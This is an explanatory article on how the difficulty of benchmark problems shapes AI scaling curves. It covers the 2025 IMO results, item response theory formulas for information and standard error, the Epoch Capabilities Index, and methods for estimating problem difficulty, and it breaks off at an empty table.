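# Benchmark difficulty and scaling curves: choosing problems that show how AI capability grows

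## Why the difficulty of a test decides what it can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The problems may be multiple-choice questions, programming tasks or mathematical proofs. The score is usually a success rate, the share of problems the model solves. Because the problems are the same for every model, developers and outside testers use the scores to compare models and track progress over time.

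*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a benchmark as a sample from all the questions someone could ask in a field, ranked by how likely a competent expert is to answer them correctly on the first attempt. Designers look for questions with clear, checkable answers and favor harder ones, so the sample is not random. A score therefore depends on the designers' choice of questions as well as on the model. A model that solves 60% of one set of algebra problems may solve 95% of an easier set and 5% of a harder one.

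### What a scaling curve plots

A scaling curve plots measured performance against another quantity, usually the computation used in training, the computation or number of attempts used in answering, or the model's release date.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To draw a scaling curve, researchers train models of several sizes, or save copies of one model at intervals during training, and run the same benchmark on each. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute and finds the relation regular enough for prediction. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does something similar for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from how well it did. Every 100 training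 steps, the researchers gave the model 1,000 problems kept out of its training, took 16 answers to each and averaged the results. They then fitted a curve to these averages that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off as the logarithm of compute increases.

After training, a model can also use more compute on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by trying again. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated attempts with 12 language models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts at each question. The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time.

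Unlike the other two, release date is not something an experimenter controls. Developers change compute, training data and methods together from one model to the next, so a curve against time shows their combined effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. The best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Building the scale required many benchmarks because each one separates models over only a small part of it.

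### Floor, ceiling and the curve of a single problem

The floor of a benchmark is the lowest score it can register. This is zero for written proofs and about 25% for four-option multiple-choice questions, which is the score from blind guessing. Two models at the floor may differ greatly in ability. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, even though GPT-2 is much better.

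A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can get on it, and it is below 100% if some of the answer keys are wrong. *MMGist* (2026), a project to build one benchmark out of 18 existing ones that combine images and text, ran 12 models on 23,250 questions. There were 695 questions that every model got wrong. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 27.8% of them, about 190 questions that had looked very hard, were defective.

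As a model's ability increases, its chance of solving a given problem follows an S-shaped curve between floor and ceiling. The chance rises slowly from near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears certainty. When guessing plays no part, the problem's difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The simplest formula for this curve, which Truong and colleagues borrow from the theory of human examinations, gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). The table applies this formula to three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2.

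| Problem | Model A (ability 0) | Model B (ability 1) | Model C (ability 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −4) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Middling (difficulty 1) | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Hard (difficulty 6) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Average of the three | 41.8% | 50.0% | 58.2% |

The average rises by 16 points from model A to model C, and the middling problem accounts for 15 of them. Without it, the averages would be 49%, 50% and 51%. The models would have improved just as much, but the test would have no problem that could show it, and a reader might conclude that progress had stalled. So models can score near 50% on a benchmark that is poorly matched to them. *STEM* (2025), a method for comparing language models on a small number of selected questions, reports that many questions in existing benchmarks are at the two extremes of difficulty.

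The informative band is the range of difficulty in which a change in a given model's ability visibly changes its success rate. It lies around the model's current ability. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much a problem reveals about ability, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) finds that this is highest for problems whose difficulty is close to the ability of the model being tested. As models improve, the band moves up, and problems that were once in it become too easy to show much further improvement.

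Model results on 2025 contest mathematics show the band. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted that year's competition problems by difficulty on a ten-point scale. Several models scored above 95% at each level from 2 to 5. At level 6 the best result was 69%, by GPT-5, and at level 9 no model solved any problems. The percentages are rough because there were just four problems at level 6 and two at level 9, but only a few levels in the middle could have separated the leading models.

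A benchmark's curve is the average of its problems' curves. If all the problems have nearly the same difficulty, the score stays low, rises sharply and then flattens out. If the difficulties are spread widely and evenly, the score rises gradually over a long stretch. If there is a gap in the difficulties, the score can stay flat while ability rises through the gap, as happened at the best-known mathematics contest of 2025.

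### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Contestants write full proofs, which human markers score out of 7 for each problem, for a maximum of 42. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the contest's coordinators had marked Google's answers and awarded 35 points, which was exactly the cut-off for a gold medal according to the IMO's *Results* page. Google's systems had scored 28 the year before, after two to three days of computation, while the 2025 model kept to the students' limit of 4.5 hours a day.

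Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress because of the difficulty of the problems. It used a scale on which Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems in steps of five. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) defines 5 as very easy for the contest, 25 as medium, 40 as hard, and 50 as "brutal", a problem that perhaps fewer than five students solve. The six problems of 2025 were rated 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Both models solved the first five and failed the sixth.

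Earlier systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025 Google had announced that a version of Gemini Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the United States national olympiad. In 2024 its AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language, had solved an IMO problem rated 40. In July 2025 it was unclear how much further the new models could go, and the exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50 that could show this. A model could solve the five easier problems without any new capability. Failing the sixth, according to Epoch AI, ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The results did not show whether general language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

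We can use Chen's ratings to work out how much the paper did not show. Suppose a system solves every problem up to some rating and none above it. Its score in each year then follows from the ratings of the 2024 problems, which were 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40.

| Hardest rating the system can solve | Points on the 2024 paper | Points on the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 21 |
| 25 | 21 | 35 |
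| 35 | 28 | 35 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 | 42 | 35 |
| 50 | 42 | 42 |

A system with a limit anywhere from 25 to 45 would score 35 points on the 2025 paper, but its score on the 2024 paper would range from 21 points to full marks, depending on its limit. A system with a limit of 25 would have gained 14 points from 2024 to 2025 without improving.

AI systems' results do not neatly match the ratings. Chen warns that the ratings are personal opinions, and they concern difficulty for well-trained students. In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but missed one rated 35. In 2025 the testing project MathArena found that no publicly available model could solve the first problem, the easiest for humans. That problem calls for a spatial insight, which the experimental models replaced with paragraphs of algebra. Because the ratings are an imperfect guide for AI, Epoch AI also read the proofs, and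 it came to the same view. For instance, the problem rated 25 becomes manageable once the solver substitutes prime numbers into the condition, an obvious step of a kind that language models had long been good at.

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, traditionally the hardest of each day, or produce a creative solution to any problem. Both models then solved problem 3. That was a surprise by the forecast's own terms, and playing it down afterwards could look like changing the standard. But Chen rated this problem 25, the bottom of the 25 to 45 range for third problems since 2000. The forecast had relied on the problem's position on the paper, which was a poor guide to its difficulty.

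Epoch AI conceded that the result was evidence of reliability, since each model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program can check automatically. Public models were well short of this at baseline. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports baseline scores on the same exam of 21.4% for Grok-4, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.1% for GPT-5. When each model was made to check and rewrite its proofs, all three solved five problems. The easier problems were therefore in the informative band for measuring the chance of a correct proof in one submission, but not for measuring the hardest problem a system can solve at all. The three models finished on the same total despite their different baselines, and human contestants bunched there too. According to Marcus in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve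 IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, only 26 of the 72 gold medallists scored above 35.

A year later, The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported full marks for models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, and an investor who tried the problems on four other models said that all four had scored 42. Plotted by year, the scores of 28, 35 and 42 form a straight line, rising by one problem each year, but the line doesn't measure the pace of progress. Models with a wide range of abilities would have scored 35, and 42 is the maximum score, so it gives only a lower bound on ability.

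Anyone who builds or judges a measurement of this kind has to ask which problems are informative for the models being tested. In July 2025 those were problems rated between about 30 and 45, and there were none. They also need to know how the mix of difficulties shapes the curve, so that they don't mistake a plateau or a sudden jump in the score for one in ability. Finally, they have to ask whether the success rate applies beyond the chosen problems. Five out of six was the score on one paper that a jury put together for teenagers. Epoch AI had pointed out beforehand that the setters might deliberately pick problems that public AI systems find hard, in which case the same models would have scored lower.

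## Calculating which problems carry information

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the chance that a test-taker will answer a question correctly. Psychologists and statisticians developed it for school and aptitude tests. Benchmark builders can use it to calculate in advance how precisely a set of problems will measure an AI model of a given ability.

### From school tests to a formula

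In the early 1950s Frederic Lord, of the US Educational Testing Service, gave each test question its own curve relating the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch independently arrived at a similar model. His *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961) gives the chance of a correct answer to an intelligence-test question as xy/(1 + xy), where x describes the person and y describes how easy the question is. A person with x = 3 has a chance of 3/4 on a question with y = 1, and 1/2 on a question with y = 1/3. Writing x as e^ability and y as e^(−difficulty) gives 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), the formula that Truong and colleagues borrowed.

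Rasch liked the model because it separates people's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the model, the number of questions a person gets right contains all the information their answers provide about their ability. A tester can therefore estimate the difficulties without knowing anyone's ability, and the abilities without knowing the difficulties. The tester can also check whether the model fits the data without knowing either.

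Rasch's formula gives every question an equally steep curve. In 1957 the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed a version without this restriction, which appeared in full in a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. Fitting hundreds of curves at once takes a lot of computing, and testing organisations did not use these models widely until the late 1970s. Birnbaum's two-parameter model is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(θ − b)))

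where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the problem and d is its discrimination. When θ equals b, the chance is 50% whatever the discrimination. A model one unit above the difficulty has a 62% chance if d = 0.5, 73% if d = 1 and 88% if d = 2. The log-odds of success are simply d(θ − b), so they rise in a straight line with ability.

### Information and standard error

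Suppose a model attempts one problem, and let y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a proposed ability explains the result, is y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its rate of change as θ varies works out as d(y − p). At the model's true ability this averages zero, since y averages p, but it varies from attempt to attempt. The Fisher information is its variance. The variance of y is p(1 − p), so

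information = d²p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If a model has a 98% chance of solving a problem, we learn little from running the test because we are already almost certain of the result. Information falls slowly at first as the success rate moves away from 50%. It is still about half the maximum at 15% and 85%, but only 19% of the maximum at 5% and 95%, and 4% at 1% and 99%. If we set the cut-off at half the maximum, the informative problems are those whose difficulty is within about 1.8/d units of the model's ability.

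The information from separate problems adds up if, once we know a model's ability, its success on one problem doesn't help us predict its success on another. Near-duplicates break this condition, so ten variants of one problem give less information than ten unrelated problems. The standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total information.

On a benchmark of 100 problems, all with b = 0 and d = 1, a model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of solving each problem, so the total information is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.20. A model with ability 4 has a 98.2% chance of solving each, so the total information is only 1.77 and the standard error is 0.75. Reducing that error to 0.20 would take about 1,400 such problems.

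Over many such tests, the models' scores would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points at ability 0 but only 1.3 at ability 4. However, the curve is about 14 times flatter at ability 4, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in ability. Going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the estimated ability by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. A perfect score gives no finite estimate, because a higher ability always makes that score more likely. A model with ability 4 would get a perfect score about 16% of the time.

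The difference between two models is harder to measure than the ability of one, because both estimates have errors. By the usual 95% standard, this test can reliably separate two models only if they are at least about 0.55 units apart near ability 0, or about 2.1 units apart near ability 4. These figures are calculated as if the problems' difficulties were known exactly. In practice researchers estimate the difficulties too, which adds error.

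### Clustering problems or spreading them out

If we plot the information from one problem against ability, the area under the curve is always d, because the information is d times the slope of the success curve, which rises by 1 in total. A hundred problems with d = 1 therefore have a total area of 100, and their difficulties only determine where on the ability scale this information falls.

The table compares the 100 problems at difficulty 0 with 100 problems spread evenly between difficulties −4 and 4, also with d = 1.

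| Ability of the model | Expected score, clustered problems | Standard error, clustered problems | Standard error, spread problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The clustered test is better for models up to almost two units from its difficulty, and the spread test is better beyond that. Clustering problems around a threshold therefore suits a test of whether a model has passed it. A scaling curve usually covers models with very different abilities, so it needs problems spread across a range of difficulties, and more of them. The spread test would need roughly 200 problems to match the clustered test's error of 0.20 at ability 0.

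Higher discrimination makes this trade-off stronger. If the clustered problems had d = 2, the standard error at ability 0 would fall to 0.10, but at ability 4 it would rise from 0.75 to 2.7. *Optimal Item Discrimination and Maximum Information for Logistic IRT Models*, by Veerkamp and Berger, shows that the most discriminating questions do not always give the most information, and derives the best discrimination for a given distance between ability and difficulty. Without guessing, it is about 2.4 divided by the distance, so d = 0.6 would be best for a model four units away from the problems. Selecting problems only for high discrimination can therefore produce a test that measures today's models very well but the next generation hardly at all. Adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each problem based on the answers so far, partly avoids the trade-off because every model gets problems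 near its own level.

### The effect of guessing

The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate, c, which is the floor of the problem's curve:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−d(θ − b)))

*The 3PL model (3PLM)* gives c, the success rate from guessing, as 0.25 for pure guessing among four options. The true rate may differ, since an AI model that can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance. With c = 0.25, the success rate when ability equals difficulty is 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

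Guessing also changes the information formula. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, gives it as

information = d² × ((1 − p)/p) × ((p − c)/(1 − c))²

If c is zero, this reduces to d²p(1 − p). For any c, setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 2p² − p − c = 0, so the most informative success rate is (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4. This is 59% for questions with ten options, 68% with four, and 81% for true-or-false questions.

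Guessing reduces the information a question carries, even at the success rate where the question is most informative. A four-option question carries at most 62% of the information it would carry without guessing, so a test needs about 1.6 times as many questions. A true-or-false question carries at most 36%.

The loss is much larger for hard questions than for easy ones. Suppose a model would solve a problem 10% of the time without guessing. Guessing among four options raises its success rate to 32.5%, so more than two thirds of its correct answers are lucky, and the problem loses 77% of its information. A problem that the model would solve 90% of the time loses only 27%. Multiple-choice tests are therefore particularly poor at distinguishing between models that can solve only a few of the problems. Subtracting the guessing rate from the score corrects the average but doesn't remove the noise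 from lucky answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Most models have taken only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks, using the models that have taken more than one to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

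expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, which is the index value, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope.

Shared models link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2, and model Z scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. A score of 12% means log-odds of about −2, and dividing by the slope gives −10, so the second benchmark must be 10 index points harder. Another model, Y, has taken only the second benchmark and scores 50%. It is therefore 10 points above Z, and we would expect it to score about 88% on the first benchmark. The real index estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

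The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while reducing the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a single value is meaningless by itself, but differences can be compared. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a testing organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

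Benchmark slopes show the same trade-off as clustered and spread problems. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the scores are equally noisy, ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal capability more sharply, but over a shorter range. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

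According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, scores are rescaled before the curves are fitted so that the rate reached by random guessing counts as zero and, for benchmarks with a known share of errors, the highest achievable score counts as one. If a tenth of the answer keys were wrong, a raw score of 81% would count as 90%. Without this step, a model that had reached the highest achievable score would appear to have problems left to solve.

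To be included, a model must have at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range remain in the data, but they do little to help estimate a model's capability. Similarly, if nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data come from the flat part of its curve and leave its difficulty poorly determined. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

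The fitted curves also show how precisely a single score determines a model's position on the index. A hypothetical calculation with Epoch AI's public code estimated this position from scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that mathematics benchmark. A score of 50% would put a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4, and a difference of 4 points is nearly enough to double or halve the time horizon. The error is the scatter of actual scores around the curve, divided by the curve's slope at that score. The figures imply a scatter of about 4 percentage points. One index point changes the expected score by about 5 percentage points near 50% but by only 1 near 95%, so the same scatter produces an error about five times as large near 95%.

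The calculation comes with a warning to take the exact curves with "a huge grain of salt". It assumes that scores scatter equally at every level, whereas real scores tend to scatter less near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI's current method allows for this by making the standard deviation proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score. With that correction, the error at 95% is about 1.7 index points instead of 4. That is still more than twice the error at 50%, and the error grows towards the ceiling at the same rate as in the example with 100 problems.

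### Is one ability number enough?

All these calculations describe each model's ability with a single number. Rasch treated this as an assumption to test, and proposed using more than one number for each person and question if the data did not fit. A model might be strong in mathematics and weak in law, for example, so the gap between its ability and a problem's difficulty would depend on the subject.

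Benchmark scores largely move together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues found that the single number in the index explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Language models all begin by learning to predict internet text, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that scores move together because this shared training outweighs whatever developers add later.

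These correlations depend partly on which models are in the sample. If the sample runs from GPT-2 to a 2025 model, almost any benchmark will produce nearly the same ranking, because the later models are better at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with model size. Standard factor analysis of public leaderboard results produced one dominant factor, which appeared to reflect mainly the number of parameters. When Kearns modelled size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the resulting capabilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. A single number can therefore describe the effect of making models larger without showing whether two models of the same size have the same strengths.

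Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what remained after removing the general factor, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they did well on tasks where they act as agents but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The article took this as weak evidence that developers improve different abilities through separate efforts, and that scores rise together because customers want all of them. If so, the general factor could weaken whenever developers' priorities diverge.

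A more direct test uses the answers to individual questions. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They fitted one version of the two-parameter model with a single ability and another with separate abilities for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but the two-ability version still predicted held-out answers more accurately, and the data practically ruled out a correlation above 0.99.

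A correlation of 0.965 between STEM and non-STEM ability still leaves room for differences. Among models with the same non-STEM ability, it implies that STEM ability has a standard deviation of about 0.26, compared with 1 across all 1,000 models. This hardly matters when comparing two models in the sample with 3 million and 180 billion parameters, but it can change the order near the top of a ranking, where models are close together. Paquin and Jain found that choosing the best 50 models by overall score missed about 11 (22%) of the top 50 for STEM. Non-STEM questions make up 78% of the benchmark, but the overall ranking followed non-STEM results more closely even after the researchers corrected for this imbalance. The division by subject is rough, though, because college biology, which requires a lot of recall, counts as STEM and formal logic counts as non-STEM.

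A single scale fits even less well when it covers people as well as models. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Estimating more abilities would help, but it requires more data. One attempt to fit four abilities to models and people together had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions about who should outperform whom.

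A single ability estimate per model is good enough for a curve that covers a wide range of models, especially if the problems come from one field. When two models are close, the gap between them may depend on the mix of subjects as much as on capability. Test builders can check this by estimating ability separately for each subject. If the estimates differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the builders should report them separately and make sure each subject has enough problems in its informative range of difficulty.

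## Estimating difficulty and assembling a problem set

The information formula requires a difficulty value for every problem. A test builder has to estimate this value from the results of people or models that attempt the problem, and a problem's difficulty for people often differs from its difficulty for models.

### The order of work

The builder first states the range of ability the test has to cover and how precise the estimates should be, which together determine how many problems it needs. With n evenly spread problems per unit of ability and a discrimination of d, the information in the middle of the range is about nd, so the standard error is about 1/√(nd). A standard error of 0.25 with d = 1 requires 16 problems per unit. The information is only half as much for a model at the edge of the spread, because all the problems are on one side of it. A test for models from −3 to 3 should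 therefore have difficulties from about −5 to 5, or 160 problems.

The next step is a pilot, in which models of different strength attempt a larger pool of candidate problems. Each attempt gives as much information about the problem's difficulty as about the model's ability, so the same formula works with models and problems swapped. A hundred pilot models spread evenly over eight units of ability would give each difficulty a standard error of about 0.28, and ten models would give about 0.9. Repeated attempts by the same ten models make their own success rates more precise, but can't show whether the problem would be equally hard for other models. The pilot should not include the models that the test will later measure, because choosing problems that a model fails lowers that model's score. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* estimated difficulties from 102 models, leaving out the six it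 was going to test and models related to them.

The builder then estimates the difficulties and checks by hand any problems that strong models fail as often as weak ones, since the answer key may be wrong. Next, the builder picks 16 problems at random from each unit of the scale. If a unit has too few candidates, someone has to write more, or the test will measure poorly in that range.

Problems that no pilot model solves go into a reserve for later models. The pilot shows that they are hard but not which are hardest. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that its fitted model gives all such problems effectively the same maximum difficulty, so it can't grade a new model that is better than all the pilot models. Once some models solve reserve problems, a second pilot can rank those problems by difficulty. That pilot must include some of the old problems so that both sets of difficulties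 are on one scale.

Finally, the builder freezes the problems, answer keys, marking rules and difficulty estimates before running the models under study. Dropping problems after seeing the scores can make a curve steeper or flatter, even if the builder doesn't mean to.

### Asking people how hard a problem is

Experts can rate problems before any model has tried them, including problems that no model can solve. Their ratings are therefore useful for roughly ordering a reserve of problems by difficulty. But the ratings are coarse, and they depend on the solver the expert has in mind. Chen's olympiad ratings, for example, describe how hard a problem is for well-trained students.

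Solving time has a natural unit and works for tasks that take minutes or weeks, and METR's time horizon relies on it. However, it mixes difficulty with length. Ten simple additions take about ten times as long as one but no more mathematical skill. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, so the longer exercise looks much harder. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, call this amalgamation and warn that it makes models look less able than they are. Solving time is also missing for people who give up, so averaging over those who finish makes the hardest problems look too easy.

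The human error rate, the share of people who get a problem wrong, is the closest human equivalent of a model's failure rate, but it is expensive to measure. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) notes that accurate difficulty estimates for exam questions have traditionally required extensive field tests with students.

Some researchers have tried to replace the students with language models. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to play a class of American students of varying proficiency, then estimated the difficulty of each problem from the simulated answers. These estimates correlated with real students' success rates at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models weaker at mathematics predicted difficulty better than stronger ones.

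A high correlation between estimated and actual difficulty shows that the problems are in about the right order, but not that the gaps between them are accurate. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models that simulate human test-takers can preserve much of the order of difficulty while placing the problems in too narrow a range. Estimates for easy questions are especially unreliable because nearly all the simulated students answer them correctly. Someone who used these estimates to space problems evenly by difficulty would therefore misjudge the gaps.

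### Do models find the same problems hard?

Problem difficulties can be estimated directly from models' results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took public leaderboard results for six datasets, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each, and fitted Rasch's model to each dataset separately. They then sorted the problems into ten equal groups by difficulty. To check the order, they ran models from the Qwen3 family, which they had not used in the fitting. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the order held for these new models too.

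They compared these difficulties with several human-based measures: the length of the question and answer, the number of reasoning steps, the school grade and, for the science questions in the ARC dataset, expert ratings of easy, medium or hard. Most of the rank correlations were close to zero. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On ARC, all the measures, including the expert ratings, had weak positive correlations. The table shows the two highest correlations in the study and some of the contrary results.

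| Human-based measure | Dataset | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | −0.28 |

Counting reasoning steps would therefore have put GSM8K in a roughly useful order, but it would have been useless for MATH, another mathematics dataset.

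These shortcuts are mostly poor measures of difficulty for people too. A school grade shows when pupils meet a topic, not how many get the question wrong, and a three-point rating is too coarse to rank problems finely. Acquaye and colleagues got much higher correlations when they compared simulated answers with real pupils' success rates. Wrong answer keys also make a problem look hard for models and easy for people. The study shows that builders shouldn't use these shortcuts to rank problems by difficulty for models, but it is weaker evidence about how much models' failures differ from people's.

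Kordi and colleagues also trained models on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups, and sometimes made a model worse on groups that were much easier or harder. A test with problems from only part of the difficulty range could therefore miss both gains and losses elsewhere.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. It measured a model's success by how closely its marks agreed with human marks, corrected for chance, and difficulty for people by how closely human markers agreed with each other. If people and models found the same questions hard to mark, the two kinds of agreement would rise together. In the most cautious analysis, the estimated effect was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to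 0.28. Some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for models. Models did worse on reading questions, where the marker has to interpret what a child meant, than on science questions.

With only ten questions, the interval is wide, so a modest link between markers' disagreement and model failure remains possible. Human markers may also disagree because the marking scheme is vague rather than because a question requires more skill. Even so, their disagreement would not have helped a benchmark builder predict which of these questions a model would fail.

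Difficulties fitted to models' results depend on which models were in the pilot. A new training method can change the order of difficulty by making one type of problem easy and leaving others as they were. Thousands of leaderboard entries are also less informative than they seem if many are versions of the same model. A sensible compromise is to use human judgement to collect candidate problems and provisionally order the reserve, set the final difficulties from models' results, and repeat the pilot when a new kind of model appears.

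### Rating the demands of a problem

Zhou and colleagues gave each problem several difficulty ratings instead of one. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a problem demands of the solver, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about which groups of things overlap might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. A story about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without her knowledge would rate high for understanding minds. They also measured how hard it is to guess the answer to each problem.

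The levels are meant to be comparable across rubrics. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 could meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. These numbers are a guide for writing the rubrics, and the researchers did not test them on people.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks, producing a dataset called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Five of the researchers checked the model's ratings by rating a sample of 900 problems themselves, with three people rating each problem, and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the resulting human ratings, on an index where a score above 0.7 counts as good. Independent raters would have been a stronger check, since these five knew the rubrics well.

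To measure a model's logical reasoning at level 3, the method takes problems that rate 3 for logical reasoning and no higher than 3 for anything else. It calculates the model's success rate on these problems, repeats this at every other level, and fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. The calculation uses only that model's own results, so adding or removing other models doesn't change its score.

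One of the models in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K, where a typical problem demands level 2 or less in each. It solved 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems that demand around level 4 and sometimes 5. It also solved a smaller share of GPQA (59.1%) than of the easier half of OlymMATH (61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning, because it requires much more scientific knowledge. A single difficulty scale could show that GPQA was harder for this model, but not that the knowledge it requires was the reason.

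The ratings can also predict success on problems a model has never tried. In the supplement to their article, Zhou and colleagues compared predictions from the full set of ratings with predictions from a single GPT-4o rating of each problem's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the chance that a problem the model solved had a higher predicted success rate than one it failed. Random guessing would give 0.50.

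| Problems to be predicted | One overall rating | Full set of ratings |
|---|---|---|
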